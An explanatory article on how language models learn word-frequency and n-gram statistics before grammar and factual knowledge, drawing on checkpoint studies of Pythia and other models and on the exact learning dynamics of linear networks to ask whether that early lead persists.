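# How language models learn surface statistics before meaning and facts, and whether the lead lasts

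## What is being learned, and what it means for one ability to lead another

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, such as the possible continuations of a sentence. A chatbot builds its answers from those probabilities one piece at a time. The network starts out random and acquires different abilities at different speeds during training. Researchers who have tested models at intervals as they train mostly report that models learn simple regularities of wording first, grammar soon afterwards, and much factual and compositional knowledge (knowledge that requires combining several things) a good deal later. People often call this order "form before content".

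The claim that language models learn form before meaning is hard to test because its terms are ambiguous. "Form" may refer to how often the word "the" appears, whether a verb agrees with its subject, or whether a medical answer reads well. "Before" may mean earlier in training, or that the finished model is still better at form than at meaning.

### Tokens, loss and checkpoints

A tokenizer, a program that runs before training starts, splits text into tokens: whole words in many cases, fragments of words in others. Training then consists of a single exercise. The model receives the beginning of a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Some models, BERT among them, fill in a token hidden in the middle of a sentence instead.)

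The loss measures how far off the model's prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats, with one bit equal to about 0.69 nats. A model that gave the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits on that token. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and 15.6 bits if it spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

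Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model does nothing but predict tokens in a large body of text. Shorter stages may follow, on specialist text or on examples of good answers. Each training step runs the model on a batch of text, computes the average loss and shifts all the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained a model of 124 million weights for a million steps, using batches of 256 sequences with 128 tokens each, or 32,768 tokens a step. The model processed about 33 billion tokens in total, going through the 5.1-billion-token data set more than six times, which is a small run by present standards.

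A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given point in training, which researchers can test later. Chang and colleagues saved 222 of them in each run, one every 100 steps at the start and one every 25,000 steps at the end, because so much changes early. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes the Pythia family of open models, likewise spaced its checkpoints logarithmically, and *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) used them. Checkpoints let researchers study how a model came to have an ability, as well as whether it has it. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that most AI research neglects how models develop, and that a model is best understood as a snapshot of a process.

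### Four things that go by the name of surface

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, so a unigram is one token and a bigram is two. Suppose a corpus has two sentences, "the dog saw the cat" and "the cat saw the bird", and each word is one token. The unigram counts are 4 for "the", 2 each for "cat" and "saw", and 1 each for "dog" and "bird", which add up to ten tokens. Within each sentence, pairs of adjacent words form the bigrams. Across the corpus, their counts are 2 each for "the cat" and "saw the", and 1 each for "the dog", "dog saw", "cat saw" and "the bird".

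A unigram model uses only the first set of counts. It gives "cat" a probability of 2/10 in every position, so the loss is 2.3 bits whenever "cat" occurs. A bigram model also uses the previous word. Two of the four words that follow "the" are "cat", so "cat" after "the" has a probability of 1/2 and a loss of 1 bit. Training pushes a network to lower its loss, and using word pairs is one way to do that.

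The same bigram model does not capture who saw whom. Given "the" as the first word, "the dog saw the cat" has a probability of 1/4 × 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/8, and "the cat saw the dog" has a probability of 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1/4, which is also 1/8. The two are equally probable under the model even though only the first sentence appears in the corpus. If the model always outputs the most likely next word, it produces "the cat saw the cat saw the cat" without end.

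Real networks go through a very similar stage. When Chang and colleagues had their models complete pieces of text after 100 training steps, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first", and one sample ran "of the first of the same of the world's". Longer n-grams help less than one might hope. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) prints a sentence from a trigram model of Jane Austen that sounds like her over short stretches but means nothing as a whole. In it, someone speaks "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed and they perceived".

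*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports that models in every family tested match word frequencies first and longer sequences afterwards. This does not by itself mean that good presentation comes first. At 1,000 steps the models had learned a good deal of surface statistics, but their text was close to unreadable. At 10,000 steps they could produce "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

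Grammar differs from n-gram statistics because its rules can link words any distance apart. In "the dogs near the cat see the bird", the verb agrees with a noun four words back, but a count of neighbouring words would favour "cat sees". Researchers usually test grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a word or a short phrase, only one of which is acceptable. The model passes if it scores the acceptable sentence higher. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, give the example of "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and the same sentence with "disgusts". Grammar and the fixed patterns of particular constructions make up what linguists call form, as distinct from what the constructions mean.

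Style is the choice of vocabulary, register and sentence length among options that grammar permits equally. After a million steps, one of Chang and colleagues' models completed "This is" with an offer of a beautiful home in a desirable part of North Vancouver. The grammar is correct and the style fits an estate agent's listing, even if no such house exists.

Presentation is how well a whole answer reads, including its fluency, clarity, tone and layout, while substance is whether the answer is right. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, using models that they trained further on German medical text. A second language model marked each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The researchers count helpfulness, clarity and engagement as stylistic, but helpfulness also depends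 on substance, since a fluent answer with the wrong dose is not helpful. Doll and colleagues point out that the five marks are not independent measurements, because the same judge gave all of them to the same answer. The factuality mark can also be no more reliable than the judge's medical knowledge.

### Lead in time, in level and in reliance

Suppose that two abilities each grow along the curve

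score(t) = A × (1 − e^(−t/T)),

where t is the number of tokens the model has seen, A is the final score and T sets the speed. The score climbs steeply at first and then flattens out towards A. The 90% point is the amount of training after which an ability has made 90% of its total gain. At that point e^(−t/T) equals 0.1, so t equals T × ln 10, or about 2.3 × T. Let the faster ability have a T of 1 billion tokens and the slower one a T of 5 billion. Their 90% points then fall at 2.3 and 11.5 billion tokens.

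| Tokens seen (billions) | Share of gain made, T = 1 | Share of gain made, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 18% |
| 2.3 | 90% | 37% |
| 5 | 99% | 63% |
| 11.5 | 100% | 90% |
| 25 | 100% | 99% |

One ability leads another in time if it reaches its 90% point earlier. Here, when the faster ability is nearly complete, the slower one has made little more than a third of its gain. The gap between them is widest at about 2 billion tokens, when it is about 53 percentage points, and is no longer visible by 25 billion.

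A finished model has a lead in level if its answers are better presented than they are correct. The curves in the table end without a lead in level because both abilities reach their final scores. A lead in level can also occur without a lead in time. Suppose presentation and correctness have the same T of 1 billion tokens, but 95 of 100 final answers are clear and only 60 are right. Both abilities pass their 90% points at 2.3 billion tokens, and more training of the same kind will not close the final gap of 35 answers.

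A lead in reliance means that the model still follows a surface cue where the cue and the content disagree. For example, if "Sydney" appears near "Australia" far more often than "Canberra" does in a corpus, a model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" has followed the cue. Most questions cannot reveal this reliance because the word that appears most often nearby is usually also the correct answer. If that is true for 90 out of 100 questions, a model that relies only on the cue scores 90%, and its curve for factual knowledge looks almost complete, even though it fails all ten questions where the cue and the answer conflict. Testing for reliance therefore requires questions designed so that the cue and the content conflict.

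### Dating an ability

To claim that one ability leads another in time, a researcher needs a date for each. The date can be either the first checkpoint at which the model passes a fixed score, say 80% correct, or the first at which it reaches a given share of its own best score.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, applied both rules to the same checkpoints and found that models agreed closely on the order of skills under the fixed rule and much less under the relative one. The researchers hypothesize that this is because a weak model can reach most of its own low best score early without being able to do the task in any useful sense. A fixed score avoids this problem but gives no date for a skill that never reaches that score.

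The 90% point belongs with the relative rules. The version that Doll and colleagues fit to their data adds a starting level y₀, since their models were not beginners:

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ)),

with x for tokens and τ in the place of T. The 90% point is again τ × ln 10. Neither the starting level nor the final score appears in it, and for that reason it allows a comparison between a grammar test and a medical exam that have nothing else in common. It is also blind to whether the gain was worth having. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a very small model, of about 100 million weights, that came out of further training on medical text with 27.9% on a four-option exam where guessing gives 25%. Had it climbed there smoothly from the guessing rate, its 90% point would lie at 27.6% correct. Doll and colleagues discard a fitted curve if it explains less than 60% of the variation between checkpoints,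 which removes curves that hardly move against the noise. A smooth climb of three points would survive.

Measuring progress as a share of the best score works less well than measuring it as a share of the gain when scores are close to chance. *Probing Across Time* counts the updates a model needs to reach 90, 95 or 97% of its best result. By that rule, a model that guesses on the exam above is already at 90% of 27.9. In one of the study's own tests, which asks whether chickens never, rarely or always have horns, the untrained network had the best result, so the rule would date the ability to before the first training step. Chang and colleagues use the point at which the loss on a token has fallen halfway from chance to the lowest value the model reaches, as *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) did for 611 words.

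All of these rules suit curves that rise and stay up, but some curves fall after rising. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) followed 15 models through 47 checkpoints each and found that scores on many grammatical phenomena dropped a little after 100 million tokens and then recovered. It suggests that the models first acquire preferences within single phrases and only later learn the dependencies that span a sentence. On such a curve, a model can pass a threshold, fall below it and pass it again, so the date of the first crossing depends on luck or local cues. Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide a lead. Someone who saved one copy every 20 billion tokens would find both abilities in the table almost fully learned in the first copy and would report no lead.

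Levels are harder to compare than dates, because scores on different tests share no common unit. Guessing gives 50% on a minimal pair, 25% on a four-option exam, and close to zero on a task that demands the exact word. Loss instead falls as a model improves, starting from 15.6 bits. The model in *MedLLM* halved its perplexity (2 raised to the power of the loss in bits) from 27.3 to 13.6, which means its loss fell by one bit per token, while its exam score stayed near the floor. That bit cannot be converted into those three exam points. Equal guessing rates would not make scores comparable either, because test writers also choose how hard the items are. A model with 90% on grammar and 60% on facts may have been given easy grammar items and obscure facts. Even on a single scale from 1 to 5, a 4 for clarity and a 4 for factuality are equal only by convention.

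Whether form stays ahead of content as training goes on may depend on whether "ahead" means learned earlier, relied on more or mastered to a higher level.

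## A small linear network whose order of learning can be calculated

Researchers usually determine the order in which a network learns by training it and testing its checkpoints. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014), in *Exact Solutions to the Nonlinear Dynamics of Learning*, analysed a network simple enough for them to calculate the order beforehand. Their analysis shows why a network might learn some things long before others, and under what conditions the lead would end, although the network they studied does not process language.

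The network has two layers of weights. It multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W₁ to get the values of a hidden layer, then multiplies those by a second matrix W₂ to get its output, W₂W₁x. Unlike most networks, it applies no nonlinear function between the layers, so a single matrix could compute the same output. Its learning is still nonlinear, because the change in each layer's weights depends on the current weights of the other layer.

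Training reduces the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. The weights start close to zero and the learning rate is low. A follow-up, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), explains that at a low rate the network goes through many examples before its weights change appreciably, so learning depends on the statistics of the whole data set and little on the latest example.

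### Patterns and their strengths

In an example from *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a network learns to output the properties of a living thing when given its name. A simplified version has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four can grow, the two animals can move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has thorns.

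The network must learn a table of which item has which property. Singular value decomposition splits any such table into a sum of independent patterns. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, and its singular value s measures its strength. The strongest pattern (s = √7 ≈ 2.65) represents the properties of the average item, with growth weighted most heavily. The next (s = √3 ≈ 1.73) separates animals from plants. The last two patterns both have s = 1. One separates the canary from the salmon, and the other separates the oak from the rose.

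Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that the starting weights line up with the patterns. Each pattern then has its own pair of weights, a in the first layer and b in the second, and no pattern affects another. The product u = ab is the strength that the network has learned so far. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and u obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

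where τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises.

The two factors on the right give an S-shaped curve. At the start, the error s − u is largest, but learning is slow because u is close to zero and each weight changes in proportion to the other. Learning speeds up as u grows, is fastest when u is half of s, and then slows as the error shrinks. By contrast, the curves in the previous section climb most steeply at the start.

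Solving the equation gives the time that a pattern takes to get from a starting value u₀ to a later value u₁:

t = (τ/2s) × ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))].

For the 90% point, u₁ is 0.9s and the formula shortens to t = (τ/2s) × ln[9(s/u₀ − 1)].

### Strength 10 against strength 1

Suppose one pattern has a strength of 10 and another a strength of 1, and both start at 0.001. The strong pattern takes (τ/20) × 11.4, or 0.57τ, to reach 90% of its full strength. The weak one takes (τ/2) × 9.1, or 4.55τ, about eight times as long.

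| Time (in units of τ) | Strength 10, share learned | Strength 1, share learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.3% |
| 0.57 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% |
| 3.45 | 100% | 50% |
| 4.55 | 100% | 90% |
| 6 | 100% | 99% |

The network learns the strong pattern first because that pattern grows faster early on. While u is tiny, s − u is nearly s, so u grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, which is ten times higher for the strong pattern. The strong pattern also has to reach a value ten times higher, 9 instead of 0.9. But the time exponential growth takes depends on the logarithm of the target, and a tenfold increase adds only 2.3 to the natural logarithm, so the strong pattern loses little of its advantage.

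The lead is far larger than in the previous section's example, since the network has barely begun to learn the weak pattern when it has learned 90% of the strong one. Someone watching only the total loss would probably miss this, because the strong pattern accounts for 10² of the squared error to be removed and the weak one for only 1². By time τ, about 99% of the total squared error is gone, but the network has learned less than 1% of the weak pattern.

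In the four-item example, the 90% points fall at 1.90τ for the average item, 2.79τ for the division into animals and plants, and 4.55τ for the differences between individual items. *Make Haste Slowly* uses a larger hierarchy and reports that the calculated curves match those of a trained network almost exactly.

### How long the lead can last

By 6τ both patterns are at full strength, and the finished network holds no trace of which was learned first. The pattern learned first ends up more fully learned than the other only under special conditions.

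One reason the lead can last is that training stops early. In a run that ends at time τ, the network learns all of the strong pattern and almost none of the weak one. With the same starting value, a run of that length takes every pattern of strength 5.4 or more past its 90% point, and a run ten times as long does the same for every pattern of strength 0.41 or more. If language has a long tail of ever weaker patterns, as seems likely, any given pattern catches up eventually, but every finite run leaves some unlearned.

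Saxe and colleagues show that a network with fewer hidden units than patterns learns only the strongest patterns, as many as it has hidden units, and that no local minimum can trap it in a worse solution. In the four-item example, a network with two hidden units learns the average item and the division into animals and plants. Even with more training, its output for the canary is full value for growth and movement but one half each for flying and swimming, which is the average of the two animals.

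*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) adds a condition that the linear theory leaves out, the amount of data. It treats learning as compression, so a complicated rule is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the rule itself. The theory predicts that a learner switches from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when there is enough data to justify it, and networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark followed the predicted sequence. On this account, a fully trained network with spare capacity can still rely on a shortcut.

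The formula orders patterns by strength, regardless of whether they are grammatical or factual, so it does not yet show that form comes before content. Such a network would learn grammar first only if grammatical patterns were stronger. They plausibly are, since verb agreement affects a large share of sentences and a minor poet's birthplace affects very few. This ordering might help explain the distributional simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use simpler statistics of their data before more complex ones. But a simple pattern would still be learned late if it were weak.

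Two papers connect the theory more closely to language. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of a model like word2vec, which represents each word by a list of numbers. The model learns, one after another, the patterns in a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the two-layer equations to a simplified next-token model and trains it on data in which some classes are much more common than others. When the researchers reweighted the loss, the model learned all the patterns at the same time. The order therefore depends on how much each pattern counts in the loss.

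### What survives in larger networks

A real language model has nonlinear layers, trains on small noisy batches and usually uses a more elaborate optimiser (the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the weights) than plain gradient descent. Saxe and colleagues found similar behaviour in a network with the nonlinear function tanh, but cautioned that this probably depends on the problem.

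Later theory has concentrated on attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each earlier token counts towards the next prediction. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, made the analysis tractable by removing the softmax, the function that turns those weights into shares. Each training sequence gave the model pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to apply the rule to a new input. The inputs varied more in some directions than in others. The model learned the directions one at a time, starting with the one with the largest variance, and the time needed to learn each was proportional to 1/λ², where λ is its variance. One simulation used variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so by this rule the last direction takes 16 times as long to learn as the first.

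Between these steps the loss stays almost flat. A model that stops training on the third plateau uses only the first two directions, whereas one that trains to the end uses all of them. The linear network therefore shows both the temporary lead and the effect of stopping early. In simulations that restored the softmax, the loss also fell in several separate drops. However, the steps depend on how the researchers write the model. When they merged the key and query matrices, which set the attention weights, into one matrix, the loss fell in a single drop.

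*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a general explanation of the plateaus. A plateau occurs while the network is near a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is almost zero although a better solution exists. Near each saddle point the network behaves like a smaller network, and when it leaves, it starts using one or a few more units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. The paper's analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks.

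The theory also predicts when the staged order should fail. If all patterns have equal strength, a linear network learns them together. Large random starting weights shorten the plateaus, though at intermediate sizes the network still learns roughly from simple to complex. A tanh network starts out like a linear one, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero, but it need not go through the later stages. That may be why the early tanh result looked so good and came with a caution.

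Attention also learns in stages because heads with larger starting weights outgrow the rest, even when all patterns in the data are equally strong. Suppose a head's weight v grows according to dv/dt = v², and one head starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009. When the first reaches 1, the second is still below 0.01, so an initial difference of about 10% has become more than a hundredfold. A sudden gain in a transformer is therefore weak evidence that the model has just reached a weak pattern in the data.

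*Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds a different sort of delay in attention models with small starting weights. In the first stage, the key and query weights stay near zero while the other weights grow quickly, because the term that would make the key and query weights grow vanishes at the starting point. The model therefore cannot yet favour one earlier token over another. This fits the observation that language models match word frequencies before they use context, although the theory concerns a much simplified model.

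Gradient descent on small batches takes finite, noisy steps, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that such steps can erase structure inherited from the starting weights that the smooth idealised process would preserve. Noise could therefore weaken stages that depend on how the heads were initialised, but its effect on an order that comes from the data is less clear. Real loss curves also tend to look smooth, as a sum of many S-curves rising at different times would. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which smooth average loss hid sudden gains in single skills, visible only after the researchers split the loss by type of example.

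The choice of optimiser matters most, because it can reverse the order. Muon, a recent optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4, adjusts each update to move the weights equally far along every direction. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version in the two-layer linear network. With this version, a and b grow at the same constant speed for every pattern, so ab grows with the square of time, and a pattern of strength s takes a time proportional to √s. A pattern of strength 10 therefore takes about 3.2 times as long as one of strength 1, so the weak pattern finishes first.

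Changing the training data is another way to even out the order of learning. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, briefly trained a small stand-in model, found the examples on which its loss stayed high, and used those more often when training larger models on mathematics. Accuracy rose by up to 18% in relative terms. In their theory, the gain comes from a weaker preference for simple features, but training more on hard examples might have helped even without that effect.

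Dragutinović and colleagues also tested reliance, using a small image classifier. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so the network could identify the digit from either its shape or the pixel. They then tested it on images with the pixel of a different digit. The network trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent followed the shape more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel. With a bright enough pixel, Muon did better than gradient descent. In the linear network, every pattern reaches full strength whatever the order of learning. In the classifier, both cues predict the same label, so once the network can answer from one of them, little error remains from which to learn the other. A network can therefore still rely more on the cue it learned first when training ends, even if it had the time and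 capacity to learn both.

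## Word-sequence statistics in the Pythia models, from the first steps to the last

The linear network learned strong patterns before weak ones, whether they concerned grammar or facts. The distributional simplicity bias concerns only the order in which a network learns the statistics of its data. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) named the bias in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, after finding it in networks that classify images. Nora Belrose and colleagues extended it to text in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* and tested it on the Pythia models.

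### Averages first, then combinations

For a set of photographs, the first-order statistics are the average brightness of each pixel. The second-order statistics describe how the brightness of each pair of pixels varies together, the third-order ones involve three pixels at a time, and so on. Statisticians call these averages moments. The first two orders determine a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution.

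*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) had already reported that networks start with an essentially linear classifier, which becomes more complex during training. Refinetti and colleagues instead studied which statistics of the data affect the network, and these can change even when the classifier stays linear. In their simplest example, a single artificial neuron separates two classes of points with a straight boundary, whose direction changes during training. At first the direction depends only on the average of each class, then also on how widely the points scatter in different directions, and finally on fourth-order statistics as well.

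Suppose the averages of two classes differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, but the points have a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. A classifier that uses only the averages gives both coordinates a weight of 1. A classifier that also uses the variance divides each difference by it, which gives weights of 1/4 and 1, so it relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate.

For deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues had no such calculation, so they built imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For the crudest imitation, they fitted a Gaussian to each class and drew images from it. These images had the same averages and covariances as the photographs but none of their higher-order structure. Two image generators produced more realistic imitations. They then trained copies of one network from the same starting weights, one on the real photographs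 and one on each imitation, and tested all of them on real photographs.

The copy trained on Gaussian images matched the copy trained on photographs for about 50 steps. Copies trained on the two generators' images matched the photograph-trained copy for longer, about 1,000 steps for the less realistic set and about 2,000 for the more realistic one. So in its first 50 steps, the network learned nothing from the photographs that it could not have learned from their averages and covariances. The same order appeared in a vision transformer and in a network that had already trained on a much larger image collection. The comparisons beyond the Gaussian are less exact, because no distribution can match the data up to third or fourth order and have no structure beyond that. The generators reproduced some higher-order statistics, but the experimenters did not control which ones.

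### Why low orders might come first

Belrose and colleagues motivate the order with a Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a sum of corrections around a point. For a single input x with average μ and loss L(x), it gives

average loss = L(μ) + L″(μ)/2 × average of (x − μ)² + L‴(μ)/6 × average of (x − μ)³ + …

Each term is a moment of the data multiplied by a derivative of the loss and divided by a factorial. If x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, (x − μ)² averages 1/4 and (x − μ)⁴ averages 1/16. If every derivative is 1, the second-order term contributes 0.125 and the fourth-order term only 0.0026, 48 times less.

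Before training, the derivatives have no particular relation to the data, so the low-order terms account for most of the loss that depends on the data's shape. During training, the derivatives become correlated with the moments, and the higher-order terms can grow. Belrose and colleagues suppose, but don't prove, that the terms grow roughly in order. Refinetti and colleagues had considered a related expansion around the starting weights instead of the average input, and pointed out that it becomes inaccurate early in training for networks that learn their own features. Their most realistic images still kept pace with the photographs for almost the entire run, so an expansion of that kind cannot be the whole explanation.

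### Word sequences as moments

Text consists of tokens, which have no brightness to average. Belrose and colleagues therefore represent each token by a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks its place in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains only "apple" and "pear", then "apple" is (1, 0) and "pear" is (0, 1), and the text "apple apple pear" becomes

(1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1).

A text can be written as a list of 0s and 1s, with one number for each possible word at each position. One of these numbers is 1 if the first word is "pear", and another is 1 if the third word is "apple". Their product is 1 only if both are true, so its average over many texts is the probability that a text has "pear" in first place and "apple" in third. A second-order moment of these numbers is therefore the frequency of a pair of words, and a third-order moment is the frequency of a triple. Belrose and colleagues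 prove that every moment corresponds to an n-gram frequency and vice versa. The words in their n-grams can have gaps between them, which the usual definition doesn't allow.

A hypothetical corpus consists of four equally common texts: "pear apple apple", "apple apple pear", "pear pear apple" and "apple pear pear". Each word fills each position half the time, as it would if a coin toss decided every word. A network that uses only first-order statistics therefore cannot distinguish this corpus from coin tosses. But "pear" comes first and "apple" third in half of the texts, compared with a quarter for coin tosses.

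A network usually first turns each token into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding. A second theorem shows that if two collections of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to some order, their embeddings have the same moments up to that order. The distributional simplicity bias therefore predicts that language models will use the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of triples.

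### The Pythia models on random text

Belrose and colleagues took models trained on real text and tested them on imitations, the reverse of what Refinetti and colleagues did. They used the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion weights and were trained by EleutherAI on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The researchers counted tokens and pairs of tokens in the Pile and used the resulting unigram and bigram models to generate random sequences of 2,049 tokens. They also made trigram and 4-gram sequences, using counts from part of the Pile.

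Text sampled from n-gram counts matches the short-range frequencies of real text and is otherwise as random as possible. On bigram text, no predictor can on average beat one that uses the bigram frequencies, and a model that expects real sentences will do worse. A checkpoint's loss on such text therefore shows how closely its predictions match the counts.

On unigram and bigram text, the loss fell steeply to a low point between 64 and 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. A Pythia step covers roughly 2 million tokens and the full run has 143,000 steps, so the low point came within the first 0.2% of training. It came earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. The loss never rose on trigram or 4-gram text, though on trigram text it levelled off at about the same stage. Changing the random seed hardly affected the curves, and raising the learning rate more slowly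 at the start of training had no consistent effect on their shape.

The models learned the statistics of the shortest sequences first, and this lead ended when the loss began to rise from its low point. After that, their predictions moved away from word and pair frequencies, even though those frequencies were the best basis for predicting the random text.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall in loss to in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. They plotted the 12-billion-weight model's loss at each position in the sequences for six checkpoints. Early in training, the loss was about the same at every position. At checkpoints after step 8,000, it was lower at later positions in a bigram sequence, where the model had more preceding text to use. On unigram text, the same effect appeared weakly by step 1,000. A finished Pythia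 model can therefore do well on bigram text without much use of the bigram counts it learned from the Pile, so its low loss does not show that it still relies on those counts as it did early in training.

Belrose and colleagues describe the evidence for this explanation, a coincidence in timing, as correlational. In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training. The researchers speculate that small models overwrite what they learned early about n-grams, while large models have room to keep it.

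Their image experiments test reliance on simple statistics more directly by setting those statistics against content. They altered pictures of one class as little as possible so that their pixel averages, or their averages and covariances, matched those of another class. A Pekinese dog with the pixel statistics of goldfish pictures still looks like a dog, but with redder fur and slightly darker grass. At about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned more than 40% of pictures altered in this way to the class whose statistics they matched, where guessing would give 10%. Later in training the networks became much less sensitive to these statistics and that share often dropped below 10%, so the early reliance on simple statistics was temporary in these networks.

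The pattern was weaker for some data sets. Handwritten digits showed little decline, probably because averages and covariances are enough to draw a recognisable digit. On photographs of house numbers, no network did better than guessing on images made from first-order statistics alone, perhaps because the colours and fonts vary so much. Belrose and colleagues did not alter text this way.

### Interactions among more than a few words

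Counting soon becomes impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens already allows a trillion possible triples. Belrose and colleagues also left out pairs of non-adjacent words, although their theorem covers them. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found a way to imitate text, including such interactions, without counting them.

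One study used simplified transformers trained to fill in hidden tokens. Their attention weights are the same for every input, and each layer's output is squared before it enters the next. A single layer can link the hidden token to only one other token at a time. Because of the squaring, each further layer doubles the number of other tokens that can act together, so a model with n layers captures interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, which need not be adjacent. The limit is 3 tokens for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six.

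Rende and colleagues trained such models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and let them rewrite real stories one token at a time. One passage from the two-layer model reads "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They then trained an ordinary transformer of the BERT type on the original stories and measured its loss on the rewritten ones:

| Rewritten text includes interactions among up to | How the loss of the ordinary transformer developed |
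|---|---|
| 3 tokens | Hardly changed after 10,000 steps |
| 9 tokens | Levelled off after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next token, also learned in this order. Its loss on text with low-order interactions levelled off within the first 500 steps, while its loss on text with higher-order interactions kept falling until the end of training.

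These curves level off, whereas the Pythia curves for unigram and bigram text rise again. The transformers therefore seem to have kept what they had learned about small groups of tokens while learning larger ones, which fits the view that the early lead of surface statistics ends because other learning catches up. The main weakness is that the rewritten stories may have kept some higher-order structure from the originals. Rende and colleagues found that further rewriting made little difference to the loss, but they could not rule this out.

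### Three simple predictors and 1,418 models

The experiments above show when models learn simple statistics. Michaelov and colleagues measured how much of a model's behaviour such statistics can account for. They used 1,418 checkpoints from many training runs of Pythia models of all sizes, models of the GPT-2 type, and 18 small models they trained themselves. The small models have three designs (transformer, Mamba and RWKV), with six random seeds for each. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward, whereas a transformer looks back at every earlier token.

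The researchers collected about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences from the web, excluding any sentence that appeared in the models' training data. For each word, they computed three quantities. One was its unigram probability, or how frequent it is, and another was its 5-gram probability, meaning its probability given the four words before it. The third was its similarity to the context, measured by comparing a vector that represents the word with the average of the vectors for the preceding words. At every checkpoint, they then fitted a linear regression:

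log P(model) ≈ b₁ × log P(unigram) + b₅ × log P(5-gram) + bₛ × similarity + constant.

They put all the quantities on a common scale, so each of the coefficients b₁, b₅ and bₛ measures how strongly the model's predictions are associated with one quantity when the other two are held fixed.

The coefficients changed in three phases:

- In the first phase, the unigram coefficient rose sharply from about zero to its peak. The similarity coefficient rose as well, while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero.
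- In the second phase, the unigram coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose sharply.
- In the third phase, the changes slowed and the coefficients began to settle.

At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities, depending on the model. At that point, a model does little more than reproduce word frequencies. The share then fell steeply but never dropped below 50%, even for the largest models.

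Model size mattered mostly after the peak. Larger models moved further away from word frequencies and closer to 5-gram probabilities. The share of behaviour explained by the three quantities fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, which also began to do better on standard benchmarks during the third phase. Their gains probably came from behaviour that the three quantities do not capture.

The timing of the phases is harder to explain. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model went through them later. The amount of text does not explain the timing either, since the GPT-2 type models and the 18 small models entered the phases after fewer steps than the Pythia models, with only a quarter as much text in each step.

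The three designs agreed closely. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of the 18 small models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even when their designs differed. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive cause of the phases. However, their Mamba and RWKV models processed only about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of a full Pythia run. The agreement is good evidence about the start of training, but little evidence of whether Mamba and RWKV would keep following word counts as long as transformers do.

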